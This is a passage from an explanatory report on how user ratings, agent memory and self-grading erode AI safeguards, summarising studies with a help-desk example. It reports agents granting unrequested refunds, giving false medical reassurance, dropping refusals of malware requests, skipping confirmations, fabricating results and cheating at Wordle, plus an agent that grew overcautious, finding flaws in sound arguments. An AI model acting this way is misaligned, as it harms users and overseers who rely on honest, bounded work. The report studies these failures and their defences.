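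### Balancing rewards and limiting optimisation

The most common remedy is to combine several rewards, but adding a reward weakens the others. In Han and colleagues' experiment, helpfulness and safety kept their weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Adding a reward for hearts with a weight of 0.3 therefore cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update describes the same kind of weakening.

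Han and colleagues suggest making helpfulness a condition instead. Suppose one help-desk article solves 80% of problems and gets 50% approval, while another solves 60% and gets 90%. If the two scores are weighted equally, the second article wins by 75 to 65. If an article must solve at least 70% of problems before approval counts, the first wins. The rule needs a measure of solved problems that doesn't come from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

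Looking at who approves of a source can help a system avoid favoring sources that merely agree with the user. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms found that items that appealed to a diverse audience were of higher quality. An internal Facebook study, for example, found that comments supported by people across the political spectrum tended to be much better than those supported by one side. A help desk could give more weight to an article that both new staff and engineers rate well.

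Another approach is to stop optimising early. After their twelfth version failed, Nie and colleagues decided that a new model should win no more than 65%, and ideally about 60%, of comparisons with its predecessor when scored by the reward model. They also treat a large difference between the scores on internal and user conversations as a warning. The next three versions kept to these limits, and engagement rose again. The figures come from one product and a handful of releases, so other operators would have to find their own limits.

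Removing a known exploit from the reward does not reliably stop the behaviour. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before scoring, so that the reward model could not favour them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### Waiting for the outcome

Measuring for longer can show that an early signal was misleading. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking for clicks alone and added watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run. When YouTube later demoted videos that it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, and YouTube would have rejected the change if it had judged it on that result. After three months, watch time had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison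 group.

A ranker can sometimes detect clickbait by waiting briefly to see whether a click leads to real reading, and penalising clickbait need not reduce clicks. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (2022) describes a seven-day test on nearly five million users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, in which the ranker learned mainly from clicks that led to real reading. The click rate rose by 1.9%. It rose by 2.6% when the ranker also took account of how long people read, though this reduced total reading time somewhat.

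Longer-term outcomes are harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that finding the ranking weights that best retain users takes many large, long experiments, and Han and colleagues found retention difficult to predict from individual replies. Retention may also be the wrong target. An employee may return to the help desk every day because a printer keeps breaking. A better measure for a help desk is whether the same fault recurs within a week, although waiting to find out slows every update.

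### Using ratings to find faults

An operator can also collect ratings without training on them. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it is a good reason to review an answer even if it is a poor basis for an automatic update. The help desk could send an article with a run of bad ratings to a technician, who would check the instructions before anyone changed the article or its rank.

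Han and colleagues' reward model also worked well as a monitor. They used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly for hearts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that followed in live tests. They suggest using it to block releases that would do worse, alongside separate checks of facts, helpfulness and safety. But an operator who generates many versions and always releases the highest-scoring one is again optimising for hearts, though more slowly.

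Nie and colleagues used predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations as extra scores for choosing which sample replies to train on, but not as direct rewards. Training therefore still optimizes for these predictions, but less strongly.

Complaints won't reveal wrong answers that please people. Williams and colleagues recommend closely inspecting conversations from the training data, since general benchmarks missed the targeted behaviour. At a help desk, the technician should also read some of the top-rated answers and check whether the laptops in question now connect. Platforms that show short surveys to a random sample of users avoid relying on whoever chooses to respond, but survey answers are sparse. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its model's predictions of the missing answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real ones.

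## How agents lose safeguards by repeating what users rewarded

An agent can pick up bad habits from ratings without any training. Its language model stays the same, but before each task the retriever adds records of earlier tasks to the model's input. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as

y = π([x; M(x)])

where x is the new request, M(x) the records retrieved for it, π the fixed model and y the response. Once the store holds different records, the same request can get a different response.

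Suppose the help-desk assistant normally checks a caller's identity before it resets a password. It skips the check for someone in a hurry and gets five stars. Another caller has to answer three security questions and leaves one star. The assistant saves both conversations with their ratings and retrieves them when the next locked-out caller asks for help. Meta's chatbots needed retraining before ratings changed their behaviour, but here a rating can take effect on the next call.

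### Refunds that nobody requested

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with a customer-service agent whose instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. The agent's memory listed a 99.5% success rate for refunds and a 2% success rate for explaining the policy. It also held six past cases. In one, a customer asked about the return policy, the agent refunded their order, and the customer gave a score of 99 while remarking that they hadn't asked for a refund.

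A new customer then asked what the exchange policy was. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refunded the customer's latest order without explaining the policy. It justified this by citing the 99.5% success rate and the earlier case. The ratings measured how pleased customers were with refunds but not what the refunds cost the shop.

In a medical version, the agent's memory held records in which users gave high scores to reassurance and very low scores to advice to go to an emergency room when their symptoms turned out to be harmless. When a user reported being shot in the chest, the agent suggested rest and deep breathing. Shao and colleagues point out that patients harmed by false reassurance may never leave a rating, so a real log could be skewed in the same way.

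The team wrote 40 such cases, ten each for sales, service, medicine and finance, and tried them on seven models. With an empty memory, no model gave an unsafe response. With the histories in memory, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the rewarded shortcut in more than 60% of cases on average. In one run, GPT-5 took it in 14 of the 40 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Across all seven models, the shortcut appeared in 63 of 70 service responses and 22 of 70 finance responses. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training. That explanation fits the finance results better than the medical ones, where the models took the shortcut in 50 of 70 responses.

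These histories were hand-written and extremely one-sided, so they show how models react to a bad record but not how often one would build up in real use. To see whether one could, the team simulated 100 rounds of customer service. Qwen2.5-72B played both the agent and the customers, and each conversation went into memory with a score. Every ten rounds, the team asked the agent ten test questions. Its behaviour stayed about as safe as before until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

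The test had only ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The paper also doesn't make clear how the simulated customers scored the agent, because the scoring instructions it prints are for a different case, in which a salesperson earns a high score only by lying about a drone.

An agent's behavior could plausibly change suddenly, because one success can give it a shortcut that it keeps using. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory kept between games and a way to find the hidden answer. Three models cheated. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but after cheating once they almost always cheated again.

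### A coding agent that stopped refusing

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested a memory of successful work that contained no customer ratings. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 real software problems in three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. Its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. The team then gave the model those strategies along with 160 requests to write malicious software.

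| | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The remaining responses after three rounds, a quarter of the total, were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, also became less safe after building up a memory from ordinary programming exercises. Its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. In a third test, agents received 30 tasks that they couldn't complete because the necessary tool was broken. Adding a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans raised the share of made-up results from 63.3% to 73.3% for one model and from 60% to 70% for another. Each increase represents only three more cases, but both are consistent with the earlier results.

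The coding experiment changed the prompt as well as the memory. The earlier prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant, while the later one added an instruction to use past strategies to complete the current task. Either the strategies or that instruction could have weakened the refusals.

### Three rounds of biased ratings

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the added effect of ratings when an agent's memory already contains bad advice. It has 108 cases that ask for advice on subjects such as health, money and privacy, and 83 in which the agent uses tools such as email. Each case starts with a mix of sound and misleading records. The misleading ones usually leave out a warning or treat one lucky outcome as a rule.

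The agent answers three related questions in a row, and each answer goes into memory before the next. In half of the runs, a language model playing a biased user also rates the answers. It marks down safe answers that cost the user something and praises risky shortcuts. These are the average shares of unsafe responses across nine models, calculated from the paper's results:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
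|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no ratings | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Advice, biased ratings | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Tool use, no ratings | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Tool use, biased ratings | 75% | 86% | 90% |

By the third round, biased ratings had added about ten percentage points for advice and six for tool use. This comparison is more reliable than the rise from one round to the next, because later questions may be harder. Even with no memory, one model's failures on the tool tasks rose from 78% to 89% over the three rounds.

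Memory clearly made advice less safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 21% of the third-round questions without memory, 55% with the misleading records and 80% with biased ratings added as well. For tool use, Xie and colleagues also ran two of the models without memory. Both failed about as often as they did with it, so memory can't explain most of those failures.

### When the records are harmless

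Since MemEvoBench puts bad advice in memory from the start, it can't show whether harmless records also weaken safeguards. Zhao and colleagues tested this by letting agents learn only from harmless tasks, such as browsing websites or tidying a simulated house, and then giving them harmful requests. Unsafe behaviour rose in all seven models on all three benchmarks. On 100 harmful browser tasks, the increase ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points.

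They also checked whether a longer prompt was enough to cause this. In a version where the agents kept adding to their memory as they worked, the team replaced the retrieved records with extra instructions of the same average length. The shares of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out were:

| Model | No records | Harmless records | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
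| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the records therefore caused most of the change, although the extra instructions also spelled out constraints and may have made the agents slightly more careful. Retrieving a larger number of harmless records at once made the agents' behaviour even worse.

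Zhao and colleagues attribute this to an "execution bias", meaning that the records show how to finish tasks but rarely when to stop. Annotators examined the cases where an agent had become unsafe. Some records contained steps that are dangerous only in certain settings, such as lighting a flame. Others contained general procedures that helped the agent do whatever it was asked. In between 18% and 39% of the cases in the household tests, however, the agent had seemed safe only because it couldn't write a plan in the required format, and it learned how from the records. In those cases it had become more competent, but not necessarily more willing to do harm.

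The same effect appears in newer models. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could update themselves with copies that could not. The assistants received feedback on whether they completed a task, but not on whether they did so safely. Across 3,435 attempts each, the self-updating assistants had 1,105 safety failures and the fixed copies had 833. In a set of task sequences chosen by searching for failures, the failure rates were 43.9% for the self-updating assistants and zero for the fixed copies. That gap exaggerates the typical risk because the search was designed to find tests that the fixed copies would pass.

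*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to ordinary complaints from users. During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, an agent asked for confirmation and the user told it to stop asking. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. Without such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of simulated high-stakes tasks. With them, the rates were 66 to 81% for Sonnet and 35 to 58% for Opus. The notes also led the agents to skip safety checks they could have run without interrupting the user.

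Of 599 notes written by five models, 93% described broader permission than the user had given. But accurate notes would not have prevented all the harm, because agents given unedited transcripts of the same conversations still took unsafe actions in 10 to 60% of tasks.

A general push towards completing tasks explains much of this, but memory can also make an agent too strict. When users described being hurt by feedback that had let errors through, Opus 4.7 saved notes about being rigorous. It then found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The best explanation is that agents apply whatever their records favour too widely. Most records are of finished tasks, so the usual result is an agent that acts when it should stop. Unsafe content makes matters worse, as Zhao and colleagues found when they added records of harmful tasks that an agent had carried out, but it isn't necessary.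 (The agent's own overgenerous grades can also decide which records count as successes.)

### Warnings, filters and corrections

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, this instruction raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%, and cut the rate of successful attacks from 20.6% to 13.1%. The agent's success rate on ordinary software problems stayed at 60%. In the cases with one-sided histories, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

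Xie and colleagues tried a safety prompt and a tool for correcting misleading records. For advice questions, the agents could also search the web. The average shares of unsafe responses in the third round, with biased ratings, were:

| | No defence | Safety prompt | Correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 86% | 70% | 50% |
| Tool use | 90% | 87% | 82% |

With the correction tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe advice fell from 80% to 30%, fairly close to its 21% without memory. The agents could also search the web, which may explain some of the drop. The tool depends on the model recognising which records are misleading, and most models got worse at this over the three rounds.

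A filter that looks for harmful content would miss a note such as "this user doesn't want to confirm deletions". Liang and colleagues found that even ratings of how far each note exceeded the user's instruction did not reliably predict how much harm the note would do. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes estimating how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour, instead of judging the memory by its text alone.

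Another option is to save examples of refusals alongside completed tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, this limited unsafe behaviour, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. At the help desk, an assistant with many saved refusals might start turning away callers who have proved who they are.

Das and colleagues instead monitored the model's written reasoning for risks it mentioned but left unresolved. For one model, Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only about 55% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its tools or its saved procedures, because the reasoning can look harmless even when the tool is faulty.

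Memory can also make an agent safer if the records come from tests of safe behaviour. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), a household agent tested and verified its ways of handling hazards before saving them. At first it did worse, for example by turning off a tap before the cup was full. With more experience it learned when to act, and it handled hazards better on 90 test tasks it had not trained on.

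## Why agents reuse mistakes they graded as successes

Most people who contact a help desk never rate the answer, so an assistant that saves notes on solved cases often has to judge for itself which cases it solved. It stores that grade with the case, and if the grade is wrong, the assistant may later retrieve a failed fix as an example of a good one.

### Agents copy the cases they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that save past tasks with their outputs. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans the path of a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the new output usually resembled the old output. This tendency, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following, leads an agent to repeat its errors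 as well as its good work.

They compared four policies for what to save. The agent could keep only its small starting set of records, save every task, save the tasks that a language model approved, or save the tasks whose output matched the correct answer. The last policy stood in for a careful human reviewer. For the hospital agent, the model's "approval" was just the agent's own signal that it had finished. These are the success rates:

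| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks with a correct output | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that saved everything did worse than agents that saved nothing new, though only barely on network attacks. Saving only what the model approved nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records but made the driving agent worse. Self-grading can therefore help, but only on tasks where the model can tell success from failure.

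To see how much the errors in memory mattered, the team reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced its past outputs with the correct paths. Performance rose immediately. The gap between the original and corrected runs widened over time for the agent that saved everything and for the one that relied on a model's approval, as each new error became an example for later tasks. The gap closed for the agent that used strict selection.

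Deleting records also depends on good grades, because a poor grader lets bad records in and later removes good ones. One policy deleted a record after several retrievals if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. With correct scores, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks, with a smaller gain in driving. Some of the deleted records resembled new tasks on the surface but called for a different solution. When a language model supplied the scores, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, and driving also got worse.

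### How a generous grade gains influence

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, describe how self-grades distort later behaviour. Let r be the grade that the agent gives a record, and let U be the record's true value, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The bias of the grade is

b = r − U

If an agent grades a failed printer fix 0.8 when the correct grade is 0, the grade has a bias of 0.8. Asadolahi and colleagues call it an Echo Gap when a memory's wrong records get inflated grades and the most inflated ones also have the most influence on later tasks. A record's influence is how often the agent retrieves it multiplied by how much the agent trusts it, and an inflated grade can raise either one.

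Take retrieval first. A system that ranks records by grade might draw each one with a probability proportional to exp(r/T), where a smaller T means a stronger preference for high grades. Suppose the help desk has 20 wrong records and 80 correct ones, and T is 0.5. With honest grades, each correct record has a weight of e², or about 7.39, and each wrong one has a weight of 1. The wrong records' share of retrievals is

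20 / (20 + 80 × 7.39) ≈ 3.3%

If the assistant instead gives each wrong record a grade of 0.8, its weight rises to e^1.6, or about 4.95, and the share becomes

(20 × 4.95) / (20 × 4.95 + 80 × 7.39) ≈ 14.4%

The assistant now retrieves wrong records 4.4 times as often. For W wrong and R correct records, the general formula for this factor is

A = e^(b/T) × (W + R e^(1/T)) / (W e^(b/T) + R e^(1/T))

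It can never exceed e^(b/T), which is 4.95 here. If the wrong records get full marks, they make up 20% of retrievals at any T, because the grades no longer distinguish them from the correct ones.

Many systems retrieve by similarity alone, so the grade doesn't affect which records come up. But the agent may still see the grade and copy a case more readily if it is labeled "solved". If τ(r) is the agent's trust in a record with grade r, grading a wrong record b instead of 0 multiplies its influence by τ(b)/τ(0). For example, if an assistant follows approved fixes three times as readily as unapproved ones, it triples a wrong fix's influence by approving it.

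Models do approve many of their own errors. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. (The scoring differed somewhat between models, so these figures don't rank them.)

### Measuring the effect on database queries

Asadolahi and colleagues then tested a full agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that the agent must turn into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For each question, the agent retrieved four earlier cases by similarity alone and saw its own verdict on each. It had approved 90% of its correct queries and 76% of its wrong ones.

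The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the four cases was a wrong query it had approved, and 61% wrong when all four were. The same pattern held within the simple, moderate and challenging groups of questions. But these groups are broad, and similar questions within a group can be hard for the same reason, so memory may not account for the whole difference.

The paper also argues that the errors compound, because bad records cause more wrong answers, which the lenient grader approves and saves. Its model of this loop predicts that 45% of approved records will end up wrong, close to the 42% observed, while the same calculation without the loop gives 28%. This match is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks, because the 28% assumes that an agent unaffected by bad records would get only 32% of questions wrong, whereas the agent with no memory got 47.6% wrong. If the same grader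 had judged those answers, about 43% of the approved ones would have been wrong without any loop.

### Why a second judge may not help

A second model can check the grades, but it will catch fewer errors if it makes the same mistakes as the assistant. Suppose the assistant has saved 100 failed fixes and approved 30 of them, and the second model also approves 30% of failed fixes. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second model will approve about 9 of those 30 and catch the other 21. If they make the same mistakes, it will approve all 30, even though its average accuracy is the same in both cases.

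Asadolahi and colleagues put this into a formula. Let V be the second judge's score and ν = V − U its error. We can split that error into a part that repeats the first grader's bias and an unrelated remainder η:

ν = βb + η

Suppose the system moves every grade a fraction α of the way toward the second judge's score. The variance of the bias, meaning how unevenly the grades favour some records over others, becomes

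(1 − α(1 − β))² × Var(b) + α² × Var(η)

With α at one half and β at 0, the first term falls to a quarter of its original size. With β at 1, it does not fall, and the second term only adds noise. When a system ranks records by grade, only uneven bias matters, because adding the same amount to every grade would leave the order unchanged. Rescaling all the grades by one formula can't help either, because two records with the same grade would still have equal grades, even if one is right and the other wrong.

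The team tried several judges on Claude Haiku's memory of factual answers. Before any correction, the correlation between the grades and the truth was 0.22.

| Second judge | Correlation of its errors with the original bias | Correlation of grades with truth after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.81 |

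The evidence check was both more independent and far more accurate than the models, so the table can't show how much each property contributed. The questions were also very hard for the agent, and only 15 of the 144 answers it had approved were correct. On questions like these, a second model with no sources to consult will often be guessing too.

Choosing judges from different companies does not ensure independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective independent votes is

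k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main set of 1,000 items, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges is less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote 77.7%. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Even so, a help desk should not treat approval from nine models as nine separate confirmations that a fix worked.

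### Correcting grades without knowing the answers

Asadolahi and colleagues' own remedy, LUCID, looks at what happens when a query runs instead of asking a model for its opinion. It flags a saved query in three situations:

- The query fails, takes too long, or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing, although the question expects an answer.
- It filters on a name or other text value that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied the value from an earlier case.

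LUCID then changes the stored grade from success to failure. It leaves the rest of the record unchanged and needs no extra model calls.

These checks miss many wrong queries, since a query can run without problems and still answer the wrong question. But 90% of the records they flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all records. If downgrading a wrong record brings a gain g and downgrading a good one brings a loss h, then downgrading flagged records helps on average when more than h/(g + h) of them are wrong. If g and h are equal, that threshold is one half.

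Over two runs with the questions in different orders, the agent answered an average of 56.9% of questions correctly with LUCID, 54.0% with its own uncorrected grades and 52.4% without memory. LUCID's lead over the uncorrected grades was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, so its size is uncertain.

In both runs, the agent did better with the uncorrected memory than with no memory, even though more than 40% of the records marked as successes were wrong. One possible reason is that a wrong query can still contain useful details, such as which tables a database has. Generous grading did, however, reduce the benefit of memory in this test.

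*From Language to Action* (2026) describes a robot agent that labelled its past attempts as successes or failures based on its own judgement. Memory helped with some models and tasks but not others, and the researchers suspect that false labels were the cause. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent that keeps adding experience without consolidating it can lose its early gains and perform worse than it would with no memory.

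A help desk could run checks similar to LUCID's. After a VPN fix, for example, it could use the network log to confirm whether the laptop connected, without relying on the assistant's assessment of its own work.

### A correct grade can still teach the wrong lesson

A grade covers a whole attempt and does not show which action caused the result. Agents often turn past attempts into short rules, and a rule can be wrong even when the attempt it came from was graded correctly.

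One reason is that agents can draw lessons from chance outcomes. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 imaginary office tasks, each with a choice of two tools. The better tool had worked in 80 to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. In one condition, the better tool failed by chance and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then saw the complete success record and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in memory, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

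Six of the 11 models accounted for most of this effect, and the others showed little or none. The effect was also much smaller when the record included a note that failures were independent. Without that note, a failure could reasonably suggest that the better tool had just broken. Using the same neutral instruction for successes and failures, and letting the model write that nothing needed to change, cut the rate to 3.1%. Nakayashiki found no comparable effect when the worse tool succeeded by luck.

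Lucky successes misled an agent in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, in which Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested two memory methods on web-browsing tasks. A map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate occasionally matched the expected answer, and the agent saved the workaround and used it on later map tasks. The earlier the workaround entered memory, the more often the agent retrieved it.

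The agent learned from true outcomes in these tests, yet memory did not reliably help. On one benchmark, a method called ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points when tasks came in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, but that gain could have been due to chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the method lowered the success rate by about 4.5 points. Early failures on hard tasks may produce worse lessons, but the cause is not settled, since giving the agent more information about each task and its errors recovered only 31% of the loss. On a second benchmark, the agent did slightly better with ReasoningBank than without memory in every task order.

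### How a deleted rule comes back

Suppose the help-desk assistant has the rule "For this printer error, reinstall the driver and restart the printer," but only the restart fixes the error. The assistant follows the rule on ten calls, and all ten printers work again. A technician then notices the mistake and deletes the rule. But the ten records remain in memory, and each shows a driver reinstall followed by success. The next time the assistant looks for patterns in its past cases, it writes the same rule again.

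Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. A rule shapes the agent's actions, the agent records those actions, and it then draws a new rule with the same error from the records. To break the cycle, the technician would also have to remove or annotate the ten records and delete any other rules the assistant had drawn from them. Better grading would not help, because all ten grades were correct. The assistant needs at least one case in which it restarts a printer without reinstalling anything, just as a ranker has to show an article before it can learn whether the article works.

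The direct evidence for this cycle is suggestive. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from attempts that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. Hard tasks could explain part of this, because they would lower the success rates of both old and new rules. The researchers did not report how many rules were in each group.

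### Storing records, rules or both

Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory over ten rounds of learning, using household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated in text. The benchmarks supplied the true outcomes, so the agents did not grade themselves. After the last round, the average success rates on new tasks were:

| What the agent kept | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All three |
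|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Records of past attempts | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Rules drawn from them | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Both records and rules | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary rules | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

On average, agents that stored rules as well as records did worse than agents that stored only records, but better than agents with no memory. Adding stored rules raised the score in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Both used Gemma, which went from 48.0% to 51.3% in shopping and from 51.7% to 56.3% in science. The science score was also slightly higher than the one with temporary rules. Gemma had the highest scores without memory, so a more capable model may be better at ignoring bad rules, but three models are too few to establish this.

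The last row of the table shows the team's own method, Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps only records of what it did and whether it succeeded. For a new task, it retrieves similar attempts and either reads them directly or has a language model turn them into advice for that one task. The advice can describe actions to imitate, give a general plan or warn against past mistakes. A bandit algorithm chooses among these options based on what has worked on similar tasks. Afterwards, the agent saves the new record and discards the advice.

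In a closer comparison, all the agents wrote advice in the same way, but some saved it and others discarded it. Discarding it raised success in all four settings tested, by 28 points for Llama on household tasks and by 3 to 12 points in the other three. Agents using this method also needed slightly fewer model calls per task on average than those using other kinds of memory, partly because they often skipped writing advice. Bad advice still has some influence, because the actions it caused remain in the records. Agents also lose the benefit of having reliable rules ready to use.

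Rules can still help. In a small test with 30 tasks, correct rules raised Qwen's success rate from 23% to 40%, while wrong ones lowered it to 20%. In shopping, a rules-only memory's score rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when a stronger model vetted each new rule. But when Wang and colleagues added those vetted rules to Anti-Persistence, its score fell from 56% to 44%, so a stronger model's approval was evidently not enough to make a rule worth keeping.

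### Checking a rule against its source

Another option is to keep the rules but link each one to the attempt behind it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this, called WikiTrace. If a rule lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt, the agent can check the original record before acting. In one case, an older memory system had saved a rule that a household task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp. The original record contradicted the rule, but the agent saw only the rule and failed a task it could solve without memory.

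Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model traced 52% of them to how the agent had used its memory. Most often the stored item was wrong, but in other cases the agent applied a sound rule where it didn't belong, misread it or overlooked a better one.

Across eight sets of tasks, the agent scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the rules alone and 90.2 with links to the records. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the links also cut the failure rate from 6.5% to 4.5%. The agent failed 9.7% of these tasks when rerun without memory, so some failures that appear to come from memory are ordinary variation between runs.

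Stored rules did much better here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues built the memory once, from attempts made without any memory, so no rule could influence the records that seemed to support it. In a help desk that keeps learning from its own cases, a rule can influence those records, and linking the bad rule to ten records of needless driver reinstalls would only make it look well supported.

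Lessons can also prevent repeated mistakes when the agent first finds a repair that works. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent that saved such lessons solved 76.9% of its repaired tasks again the next time it saw them, compared with 52.4% for an agent without them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), however, found that many self-written lessons helped with closely related tasks but hurt performance on tasks that only looked similar, and that broad lessons did the most damage. Errors built up when the agent chose lessons only because they improved the case they came from. At the help desk, a rule drawn from one printer fault would need testing on other faults, including some where the driver should not be changed.

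## What happens when generated answers are retrieved as sources

Write-back means saving a system's own answers in the store it retrieves from. A saved answer becomes an article that later answers can cite as evidence. The agents in the previous section instead copied what they had done on earlier tasks.

Retrieving generated answers as sources can be useful. If a help desk has four articles that each explain part of a VPN fault, and a saved answer combines them, the assistant doesn't have to combine them again. On the open web, generated answers become sources without anyone planning it. Someone asks a chatbot a question and publishes the answer as an article, a search engine indexes the article, and the chatbot retrieves it for the next person who asks.

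### How one guess becomes two sources

Suppose an employee asks whether the VPN client works on the company's new tablets. No article covers this, so the assistant guesses that it works in "compatibility mode" and saves the answer. When a second employee asks the same question in different words, the search finds the saved answer. The assistant writes a new answer that cites it, and saves that too. A third employee then gets an answer with two sources that agree, although both come from the original guess.

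Agreement is worth much less when one source copied the other. Say a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone checks, and each source is right 80% of the time. One source in favour raises the probability to 80%. Two independent sources that agree raise it to

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

If the second source copied the first, the probability stays at 80%. If the first source was a blind guess, the probability stays at 50%, no matter how many copies the store holds.

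### How much generated text search returns

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of crawlable pages by August 2026. This estimate corrects for the errors of AI detectors. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected.

Chatbots regularly cite AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and a detector classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found much higher figures for ChatGPT, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. They also counted pages that mixed human and AI text, and most of their questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city.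 For their other questions, the June figure was 27.5%.

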